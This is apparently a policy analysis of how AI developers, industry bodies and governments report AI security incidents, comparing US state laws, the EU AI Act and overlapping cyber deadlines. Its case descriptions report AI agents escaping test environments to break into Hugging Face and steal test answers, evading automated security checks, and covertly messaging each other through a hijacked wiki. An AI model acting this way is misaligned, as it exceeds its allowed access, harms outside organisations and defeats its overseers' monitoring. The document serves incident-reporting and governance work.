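All six members have their headquarters in the United States. Developers that are not members include xAI, France's Mistral, and all the Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The three largest American cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are members because they also develop AI, but Oracle, CoreWeave and the Chinese cloud companies are not members. If the thieves had rented their servers in Ireland, Brazil and Malaysia from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, one message through the Forum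 might have reached all three providers, but thieves who knew this would rent from non-members.

Hugging Face isn't a member either, so in July it couldn't have used the Forum to ask whose agents had broken in.

### The planned AI-ISAC and CISA's playbook

The US government has intended to fill this gap since July 2025, when the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC led by DHS. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. It could therefore, in principle, include a developer, a data-centre owner and a bank that all use the same model.

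Progress has been slow. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described the plan as a "pre-decisional memo" with several options still open and no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Andersen wanted to get the design right so that companies would not feel they needed to build a parallel group, but six months later they proposed one.

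By early December no launch appears to have been announced, and it has become less clear who would be in charge. In October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and operators of critical infrastructure (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). CISA, the part of DHS with the most experience of this work, has been missing from the task force, and experts said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). These organisations are mostly the victims of an AI emergency. For AI developers,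 according to EconoTimes' summary, the task force discussed standards.

Meserole would prefer the government to strengthen existing channels, arguing that building on trusted relationships is faster than starting new institutions. Many developers already have a voluntary channel to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Meserole's approach is probably right for those developers, but it does little for companies like Hugging Face that don't have those relationships.

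A playbook that CISA published in January 2025 explains how companies can share information about AI-related security incidents and flaws, what protections apply, and what CISA will do with the information. CISA wrote it with American and foreign partners through a programme called the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. Two rehearsals of AI security incidents also included international participants, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Of the arrangements described here, the playbook comes closest to a route from an AI company to a foreign government, but it depends on how well CISA functions, and no company has to use it.

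### The Linux Foundation's proposed exchange

The parallel group that Andersen hoped to avoid is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation, which hosts shared software projects for companies that otherwise compete, published a draft in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* on 4 August 2026. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write it as members of the Open Secure AI Alliance. SAFE is modelled on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety, and it remained a proposal open for comment.

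According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report when an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects something is wrong. They would also report certain near misses and keep the agent's logs. Members would have to report an incident even if the agent believed it was in a simulation.

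Under the draft, members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. A confidential report to the exchange would be due within four business days, a preliminary public report within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days.

Four business days is too slow for an alert. The break-in began on Saturday 11 July. Even if OpenAI had discovered it immediately, it could have reported it as late as Thursday 16 July and still met the deadline. By then the attack had been over for three days and Hugging Face was announcing it publicly. The deadline looks better for near misses. If the draft's near-miss rule covers an event like the takeover that OpenAI found on Sunday 5 July, a report would have been due by Thursday 9 July, two days before the break-in.

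But when the draft came out, Hugging Face was in the alliance, while OpenAI and Anthropic were not. If the July break-in happened again with the same memberships, the source would be in the Frontier Model Forum and the victim in the alliance, and neither body would include both.

Going by Axios's description, SAFE's triggers also leave out the theft in California, because people, not an AI system, stole the model. The Forum covers attempts to steal models but does not clearly cover escapes.

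### Could an industry body be the companies' focal point?

An international alerting body could deal more easily with one industry body, such as an ISAC, than with hundreds of companies. An official in Brasília who gets a midnight message from an unknown engineer cannot easily tell whether it is genuine, but an ISAC has already checked who the engineer works for. Its analysts can also recognise when several odd reports describe the same event. In July, an intermediary with evidence from both OpenAI and Hugging Face might have connected the two companies' evidence sooner than they did.

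Companies might also tell such a body things they wouldn't tell a government. But FS-ISAC can keep reports anonymous partly because it has 5,000 member firms, which can only guess which of them reported a theft. If one of six AI developers reported the theft of a trillion-parameter model that is good at breaking into banks, the other five would soon have a fair idea which developer it was.

The Forum's American membership is a more serious problem. Its members also use it to exchange evidence against Chinese companies, so it is hard to imagine DeepSeek reporting an escaped agent to it, or Beijing treating its alerts as neutral. Mistral might hesitate too, and admitting more members would help with that, but it probably wouldn't persuade DeepSeek.

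The Forum's dependence on its members' support could also affect which warnings go out, since its staff might receive one that would embarrass a member. Under a rule like FS-ISAC's, the company that sent the information could also refuse to let it go abroad. A small firm reporting a large member's runaway agents would have reason to wonder how hard the staff would pursue the matter. The SAFE draft proposes independent governance to prevent any vendor from controlling the findings, and would admit government agencies only as "non-controlling observers". Yet in the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI*, a supporter calls the coalition "NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance", and Nvidia sells chips to many of the companies that would be reporting.

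Legal protection is also unsettled. SAFE has no formal safe harbour. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* points out that ANCHOR-CI, a new DHS forum for talks with infrastructure companies, lacks the liability protections of the council it replaced.

An industry body looks useful as a channel for warnings, but relying on it alone seems risky. It could keep an up-to-date list of duty officers, match reports from different companies, and vouch for a sender who wants to stay anonymous. A company should still be able to contact the alerting body directly, especially if the company isn't a member of the industry body or is warning about a member. Members would also need to agree before an emergency on what the industry body may share. For instance, they could agree to treat any alert about stolen weights or a runaway agent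 as GREEN from the start. They could also let the industry body's staff pass on the technical details without naming the sending company if nobody there answers within half an hour.

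## Working out which governments must be told

While the Californian developer's security team calls cloud providers, its lawyers work out which governments the company must notify. No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI agents have broken out and hacked someone, as Fischer and Presta point out in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). The reporting duties written specifically for AI come from three American states and the European Union.

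| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Who receives it | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Now |
| RAISE Act, New York | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incident | The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General | January 2027 |
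| AI Act, Article 55, EU | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incident | The European Commission's AI Office | Now |

For the stolen model, these laws give an odd result. The developer probably owes a report to Brussels and none to its own state.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The three state laws define a "critical safety incident" identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. There are four kinds:

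1. Someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

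The theft would belong in the first category if someone had been hurt. Until then, the developer could know that copies of its model were in Ireland, Brazil and Malaysia and not have to report it under any of the three laws. This defeats the purpose of an alert, which is to warn governments before anyone is hurt.

The Illinois law covers only companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before and are developing a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train an equally capable model without being covered.

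It's also unclear how much the receiving offices could do. Arnold and Llerena note that existing laws require little more than the date of an event and a brief summary, and both want authorities to have the power to investigate. In Illinois, the emergency agency and the Attorney General can enforce the law, but private citizens cannot sue under it. California's Office of Emergency Services must send the state legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, starting on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A yearly report may help lawmakers revise the law but won't help anyone contain an incident.

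### The July break-in under state law

OpenAI's agents injured nobody at Hugging Face and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the first three categories don't apply. The fourth has several parts, and each is debatable.

*Did the models deceive OpenAI to get around its controls?* They bypassed the restrictions on their test environment and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this might count as deception but could also be a system using every available means to finish its task. Later evidence makes deception more plausible. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding humans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

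The behaviour arguably occurred outside a test designed to bring it out. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, but inside a closed environment, and as far as anyone knows it had not designed the test to make them deceive it or attack a real company.

*Did the break-in demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk?* Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest requirement to meet. An AI system that can break into a company without being told to is more dangerous than one that can't, but most improvements in ability make a model somewhat more dangerous, and stealing test answers is far less serious than causing 50 deaths.

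*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, reports that California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. That is a defensible reading of the wording, but the wording requires a company to work out whether its model was deceptive and how much catastrophic risk has grown before it knows whether it must report. The state needs the report to help answer those questions. As of late November, Fischer and Presta had found no breakout that clearly met the definition.

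### Article 55 and unreleased models

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

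The July attack clearly doesn't fit the health or infrastructure categories, and nothing public points to a breach of fundamental rights. Harm to property is the closest match, because the agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers and copied private repositories, and the company had to clean up after them. Fischer and Presta still think the definition arguably doesn't cover the attack. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, so it would cover both the July attack and the Californian theft, but it isn't binding.

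A harder dispute is over which models the reporting duty covers. OpenAI has said that an unreleased internal research model carried out most of the break-in. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the incident therefore probably falls outside the duty. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 55(1)(c), the reporting clause, applies to providers of models already on the market. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026) argue instead that this incident was reportable, although future ones may not be.

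There are at least two ways to argue that the duty applied. One relies on a second model that Arnold and Llerena say took part in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had already put Sol on the European market, the duty could apply because of Sol, even though the other model did more. The duty would then depend on which models happened to take part, and the next escape might involve only unreleased models.

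The argument from Sol seems stronger than the other argument, which is that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions" and that Hugging Face's servers count as such conditions. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and nobody at OpenAI planned a trial on those servers.

Küsters is right that the law itself creates the gap, whichever side wins. Companies run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before they release a model, when the exemption applies.

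OpenAI notified the AI Office about Hugging Face anyway. The office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 and began using them in October. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said on 14 October that the office had sent requests for information about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but Constantin cites a Euronews report that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained access to three outside organisations that summer. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, which the AI Office had found insufficient.

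Some lawyers say the Act's research exemption covers these tests. If either company relies on that argument, the Commission will have to decide whether it agrees, and other developers will then know more about what they must report.

### The German wiki and RubyGems

Two other OpenAI incidents fit the list of harms even less well. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, writing roughly 18,000 posts in two months. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The company called it misalignment, meaning its models had acted in ways it did not intend.

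Press reports conflict on whether OpenAI told the AI Office, and the public record doesn't settle the question. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that a report had arrived but would not say when OpenAI sent it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says that OpenAI did not report the wiki incident. Both outlets refer to the Commission's warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so one may have misunderstood which incident the spokesperson was discussing.

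The second case involves RubyGems, an online registry from which programmers download software. Independent researchers reported in September that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted attack. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had not filed a formal report.

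Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly. That is plausible, and the reading may well be correct, since neither case has a demonstrated victim of the kind the Act lists. But agents that set up a hidden message channel on someone else's website are a warning sign even if they don't damage the site. OpenAI's agents also used an improvised message board inside the company before the July break-in. If the AI Office had heard about the wiki in the spring, it could at least have asked what else the agents were doing.

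### Washington's demand for immediate disclosure

In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa forms and the false police tip, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Its leaders warned the companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", as Stan reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

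No law backs the demand. The task force has no statutory authority, as Stan notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), and according to a White House account, its first formal meeting on 15 October did not cover new laws or rules. President Trump called the accord that AI executives signed with him in September "morally binding". A company might still comply to stay on good terms with the White House, but it would have no legal definition of what it had to disclose.

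At that meeting, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to build a reporting system meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The system would cover much more than the state laws do, and the Californian theft would presumably count as a breach.

The voluntary guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA appeared the next day. "Notify Government" is the ninth of its ten key practices, and Hoefer notes that it sets up channels to all three agencies for incidents and near misses. But its central category is an agent acting without instructions, so the guidance doesn't clearly cover reporting a theft by human hackers.

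On 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to The Next Web's *Donald Trump's AI task force takes on the hacks* (2026). As of early December, none appear to have come out. The task force has 120 days to do its work, starting from 15 October, when it adopted its charter, and ending in mid-February 2027. Until Michael's system exists, a developer that wants to obey the demand has to choose among several agencies and decide what counts as a safety incident.

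Congress could replace the demand with a legal duty to report. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a bill called the FRONTIER Act would require any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report incidents, whatever its revenue, so the bill would cover the start-up that Illinois leaves out.

### Cloud providers that host other companies' models

None of these AI laws appears to require a cloud provider to report an incident involving a model it only hosts. The state laws apply to companies that develop frontier models, and Article 55 applies to the model's "provider", meaning the company that puts it on the market. A company that only rents out the machines is neither. Amazon, Google and Microsoft may have to report incidents involving models they built themselves, but that doesn't require them to report a customer who is running someone else's stolen model.

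General cybersecurity law covers somewhat more. The EU's NIS2 directive requires cloud providers to report significant incidents that affect their own services. In July, however, Modal's platform was working as intended while OpenAI's agents misused a customer's application on it. A data centre in Ireland that ran a stolen model without any fault in its own services would be in a similar position.

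The federal guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it says its practices may also apply to those that deploy them. It could therefore cover an outside testing lab, which the state laws would cover only if the lab also built frontier models. Developers sometimes have outside labs run their tests. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during one such test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Even the federal guidance does not clearly cover a cloud provider that only supplies the computers.

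A cloud provider that suspects a customer of running a stolen model can call the developers, the police or nobody, and these AI laws don't favour any of the three.

### How broad the triggers should be

GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, proposes seven changes to the state and EU rules. Two would widen the triggers by requiring companies to report near misses and to report incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. Together these two changes would have removed most of the doubt about Hugging Face and might have required a report on the administrator-level takeover that OpenAI found on 5 July.

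A third proposal, more reliable attribution of agents, would help most with alerts. If agents had carried a reliable sign of who was running them, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI on 16 July, the day it announced the break-in. GovAI also wants rules on which data developers must preserve, since investigators can't reconstruct an attack from deleted logs.

The other three proposals are mostly about learning from incidents afterwards. Independent investigators would examine serious incidents and near misses. Governments would try out safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly. Developers would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that the repairs were made and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

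Arnold and Llerena would also widen the triggers, but would reduce the paperwork in exchange. Companies would report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected ability to hack or a failed safeguard. If a full report would get in the way of containing the damage, a simple notice, very close to an alert, would be enough at first.

There are good reasons to keep reporting triggers narrow. Broad duties could discourage companies from confiding in one another, as the Frontier Model Forum fears, and could overwhelm small state offices with reports. If the summer's test escapes did run into the hundreds or thousands, an office that received a report on each would struggle to find the few that mattered. Hoefer also points out that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to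 a safety researcher.

Clear definitions are also hard to write. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, compares "critical safety incident" with the terms of a 2022 federal law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, the definition of a reportable incident is still not settled. Death and injury are at least criteria that a lawyer can check quickly at any hour.

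These arguments are stronger against broad duties to file detailed reports than against a duty to send three lines when someone steals a model's weights. Such thefts should be rare and are fairly easy to define, and reporting one doesn't require anyone to judge what a model intended. Making weight theft a reporting trigger in the state laws, without requiring that someone be hurt, would help an international alert system more than a broad duty to report strange behaviour.

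### Whether the recipients may warn other countries

A company that files every required report still can't assume that other countries will learn of the emergency. California's law allows the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not to foreign governments, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. Before passing a report on, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. A report could reach the Irish government if California sent it to the federal government, which then passed it on, but the state law requires neither step.

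Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some state laws also restrict sharing what companies report about their internal use of models. Evidence of a dangerous new ability could end up with a state emergency agency that has no one to assess it.

The EU's rules are somewhat better. Under Article 55, reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, so Ireland might learn of the theft through the AI Office. The Act also permits sharing with non-EU countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. A warning could therefore reach Brazil or Malaysia if they had signed such an agreement, but Article 55 does not require the AI Office to warn them.

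In the Australian case from June, neither the state laws nor Article 55 required OpenAI to tell Australia that one of its agents had entered the Medicare statistics portal, which left the decision to the company. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the entry to tell the Australian government, and then sent an email to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

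## Meeting conflicting deadlines and formats

No deadline applied in the Australian case, but in other cases a company may face half a dozen deadlines at once, ranging from one hour to fifteen days. The time limits start at different moments, and most reports go to a separate office on a separate form.

### The deadlines

| Rule | Who reports | Clock starts | First notice | Later reports | Recipient | In force |
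|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Frontier developers | Discovering the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No fixed schedule | Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety agency for the 24-hour notice | Yes |
| RAISE Act, New York | Frontier developers | Learning of the incident | 72 hours | No fixed schedule | Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
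| SB 315, Illinois | Large frontier developers | Reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | No fixed schedule | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | January 2027 or 2028 |
| Code of Practice, EU | Developers that signed it | Learning that their model was involved | 2 to 15 days | Every four weeks, then 60 days after the incident is resolved | AI Office | Yes, voluntary |
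| GDPR, EU | Companies in charge of personal data | Awareness | 72 hours | As facts emerge | Data protection authority | Yes |
| NIS2, EU | Cloud providers, among others | Awareness | 24 hours | 72 hours, then a month | National cyber authority | Yes |
| DORA, EU | Banks and other financial firms | Classing the incident as major | 4 hours, and within 24 hours of awareness | 72 hours, then a month | Financial supervisor | Yes |
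| CIRCIA, US | Critical infrastructure companies | Reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 after paying a ransom | When important facts change | CISA | No |
| Incident reporting measures, China | Companies running networks in China | Discovery | 4 hours, or 1 for critical infrastructure | 30 days after the response ends | Provincial internet regulator, or sector regulator and police for critical infrastructure | Yes |

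Illinois's reporting period begins when a developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law's effective date is less clear. The legislative tracker BillTrack50 gives 1 January 2027 for the whole law, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the core duties take effect a year later.

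In the EU, the AI Act itself only requires developers to report "without undue delay". The numbers of days come from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them:

- two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights
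- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

Companies get more time to report a death than a theft, perhaps because they need longer to find out whether their model contributed to someone's death, whereas they should know fairly soon whether a file has left their servers.

Several of these deadlines apply to a cloud provider's customers. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a provider that only stores other companies' data must tell those companies about a breach without undue delay, and they then have 72 hours to tell the authority. DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms, requires a bank to report incidents itself. The bank may have only four hours, and it can't say much until the provider explains what went wrong. In China, foreign cloud companies usually work through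 local partners, so the partner would probably file the report.

CIRCIA, the 2022 US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, still has no final rule. CISA proposed one in April 2024 and missed Congress's deadline of October 2025. It then aimed for May 2026, but a lapse in its parent department's funding delayed a round of public meetings. By July, it expected to finalize the rule by September, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule reached the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November. It does not appear to have been issued since. Until it is, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, and reporting is voluntary for companies.

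A developer that sells to the US government may soon have another deadline to meet, because planned rules would give federal contractors 72 hours to report a breach (Starks, 2026, *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*).

### A break-in on a Friday evening

Suppose one company trains a frontier model, rents out computing, and has customers in California, Germany and China in 2027. New York's law is in force by then, and we assume Illinois's is too. All times are UTC.

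- **Friday 8 January, 18:00.** An alarm shows an intruder using an administrator's password. Services have stopped for customers in all three places.
- **Friday 20:00.** Staff conclude that the outage is serious enough to report under NIS2.
- **Friday 22:00.** They confirm that the intruder has copied the weights of the company's newest model.
- **Friday 23:00.** A German bank that uses the service classes the outage as a major incident.
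- **Saturday 06:00.** Logs show that the intruder also took personal data about German users.
- **Sunday 10:00.** The company learns that the thieves have used the stolen model to attack a hospital in California, injuring a patient. Other hospitals may be next.

| First notice due | Recipient | What started the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 22:00 | Chinese provincial internet regulator | The alarm on Friday at 18:00 |
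| Saturday 03:00 | BaFin, the German financial supervisor (from the bank) | The bank's decision on Friday at 23:00 |
| Saturday 20:00 | National cyber authority under NIS2 | The finding on Friday at 20:00 |
| Monday 10:00 | Public safety agencies in California and Illinois | The danger to hospitals, known on Sunday at 10:00 |
| Tuesday 06:00 | EU data protection authority | The logs on Saturday at 06:00 |
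| Wednesday 10:00 | New York and Illinois | The injury, known on Sunday at 10:00 |
| Wednesday 22:00 | EU AI Office | The confirmed theft on Friday at 22:00 |
| Monday 25 January, 10:00 | California's Office of Emergency Services | The injury, known on Sunday at 10:00 |

These times count every hour of the weekend. EU rules on calculating time limits may allow slightly longer in some cases, but a company would be unwise to plan on it. A second, more detailed NIS2 notification is due on Monday at 20:00. If CIRCIA were in force and covered the company, it would probably have to report to CISA at about the same time.

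The company would have to notify the Chinese regulator first, by 22:00 on Friday (06:00 on Saturday in Beijing), just as it confirms that the weights were stolen. It would have no deadline for notifying any federal office in Washington, although the White House would expect to hear immediately. It would have until the following Wednesday to tell the AI Office about the theft.

The clocks also start at different levels of knowledge. California's starts when the developer *discovers* a critical safety incident. The theft doesn't become one until somebody is injured, so this clock doesn't start on Friday or Saturday. The GDPR's clock starts with *awareness*, which European data protection authorities take to mean reasonable certainty that a breach has affected personal data. Illinois and CIRCIA use *reasonable belief*, which requires less evidence. If an analyst noticed at 02:00 on Saturday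 that the intruder had opened a database of German users, a clock based on reasonable belief might start then, while one based on awareness might not start until 06:00, when the logs showed that the intruder had taken the data.

Four hours matter little to a data protection authority, but they matter more to a company that might be fined for missing the deadline. Its lawyers will want a record of who knew what at each hour, and someone has to keep that record while the intruder may still be in the company's systems.

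### Contradictions, lost time and late reports

The company's early reports will probably differ. On Friday night it can tell the Chinese regulator little more than that services are down and someone has misused a password. The bank tells BaFin about an outage. By Saturday evening the company can tell the NIS2 authority about stolen weights, and on Tuesday it tells the data protection authority about stolen personal data. Each report may be true when sent. But if the four recipients compare the reports a month later, it could look as though the company kept changing its story or told some governments less than others.

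The industry group DIGITALEUROPE complains in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) that the EU's scattered deadlines force companies to file premature updates. Its members would like fewer duties, so some scepticism is fair, but the worked example supports the complaint. The official DORA form, published on EUR-Lex, handles the problem fairly well by letting a bank correct its earlier answers with each new report and even reclassify a major incident as non-major.

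Reporting also takes people away from stopping the attack. Ropes & Gray's *NIS2 and GDPR reporting templates* describes a ransomware attack on a cloud provider with customers in several EU countries. If the provider has a main establishment in the EU, it can send its GDPR notice to one lead authority. Otherwise it must notify each country separately, and in Germany that can mean notifying the authorities of up to sixteen federal states. If each form took half an hour, the German forms alone would take one person eight hours. The firm's lawyers also expect separate NIS2 reports to each relevant national authority. That may overstate the burden for cloud providers, since NIS2 generally puts them under the jurisdiction of the country where they have their main EU establishment.

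A lawyer can fill in the company's name and address, but only the engineers know which servers the intruder reached, and they are busy trying to lock the intruder out.

American companies have similar complaints. In 2023, a federal council counted 52 existing or proposed federal rules on reporting cyber incidents, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline*. No single company is subject to all 52, so the count is better evidence of how scattered the rules are than of what they cost. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) cites a projected saving of €5 billion by 2029 from the EU's plan to simplify its digital laws. That figure also covers cookie rules, data protection and much else, so it doesn't measure the cost of overlapping incident reports.

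One EU rule can make reporting conflict with repair. After a serious incident involving a "high-risk" AI system, such as one used in hiring or credit scoring, the provider must notify the authorities before it investigates by altering the system in a way that could hide the causes. The rule does not cover general-purpose models as such. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* gives overwritten training data and disabled monitoring tools as examples of changes to watch for. Preserving evidence is sensible, but the rule gives an engineer who wants to wipe an infected server a reason to consult lawyers first. Requiring only a very short first notice would at least reduce that delay.

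Some reports come late on purpose. Under California's law, the company gains nothing by sending a flawed report on 11 January when it could send a correct one on the 25th, so a careful lawyer would probably recommend waiting. The new GDPR form may have a similar effect, because it calls for more detail than the law's minimum and companies still have only 72 hours to collect it. Deadlines that run from when a company becomes aware of an incident also give it a mild incentive to reach conclusions slowly. Illinois's wording makes this kind of delay harder, because the deadline depends on the facts a company has learned, whether or not anyone there has drawn the obvious conclusion.

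Shortening every deadline would not solve this, because it could bury the urgent reports. Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* says that when CISA proposed its CIRCIA rule, companies warned that the broad definition of an incident would flood the agency with reports of minor incidents, though these companies would have had to write the reports themselves.

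### Attempts to simplify reporting

The EU has come closest to letting companies file a single report. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a portal, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, that would pass each report to the right authorities. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* explains that the portal would serve six sets of rules, including GDPR, NIS2 and DORA. The Commission also wanted to extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and limit it to high-risk breaches, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*.

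The Council of the EU's June note, *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2016/1679* (2026), records national governments' objections that the portal would complicate incident response and could endanger information systems and national security. These worries are reasonable, because a database of every serious break-in in Europe would be an attractive target for attackers, and an attack that took the portal down would cut off companies across the EU at once. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *EU proposes single entry point for cyber incident reporting* that the portal could become a "single point of failure".

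On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed on a weaker version, with one entry point per country and an EU-level information point. They can't start negotiating with the European Parliament until it has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Parliament does not appear to have adopted one by early December.

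Even the original portal would have helped an AI developer only partly, because the AI Act was not one of the six. DIGITALEUROPE wants to add it. Without that change, the company in the example would still file separately with the AI Office.

Work on common forms has moved faster. On 26 May 2026, national authorities, the Commission and ENISA agreed on shared templates for NIS2 reports, which the Commission plans to make mandatory, according to the European Commission's *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting* (2026). Data protection authorities drafted a GDPR template two weeks later, but each can decide whether to use it. Ropes & Gray point out that a company using a shared form must still log in to several websites and meet several deadlines. But staff could write most answers once and copy them, which would also make the reports less likely to contradict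 each other.

In the United States, how well reporting requirements fit together depends largely on the CIRCIA rule. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Nobody outside government can check that yet. The law firm Wiley notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the draft final text is not public, and lists harmonisation among the questions still open. In November, CISA released a new voluntary form that describes attacks using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used vocabulary for what hackers do. This should make reports easier to compare, although CISA did not say whether companies will use the same form once CIRCIA applies.

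Two international formats also exist, though neither changes a deadline or provides an office that takes calls at night. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial regulators from the major economies, published FIRE (Format for Incident Reporting Exchange) in 2025. It gives financial firms one set of fields for reporting cyberattacks and other operational failures, and each regulator can choose how much of it to adopt. The OECD published a common framework for AI incidents the same year, with 29 criteria.

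The OECD framework is closer in subject, and the Commission's draft guidance aims to align AI Act reporting with it where possible. But the OECD defines an AI *incident* as an event that has already caused harm, and calls an event that could cause harm an AI *hazard*. On Friday night the stolen model would arguably still be a hazard, so an alert system that accepted only OECD incidents could not take a report about it until it had caused harm.

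FIRE may be more useful as an example of how to proceed. Financial regulators could agree on what a report should look like without first agreeing on what counts as a serious incident or how quickly to report one.

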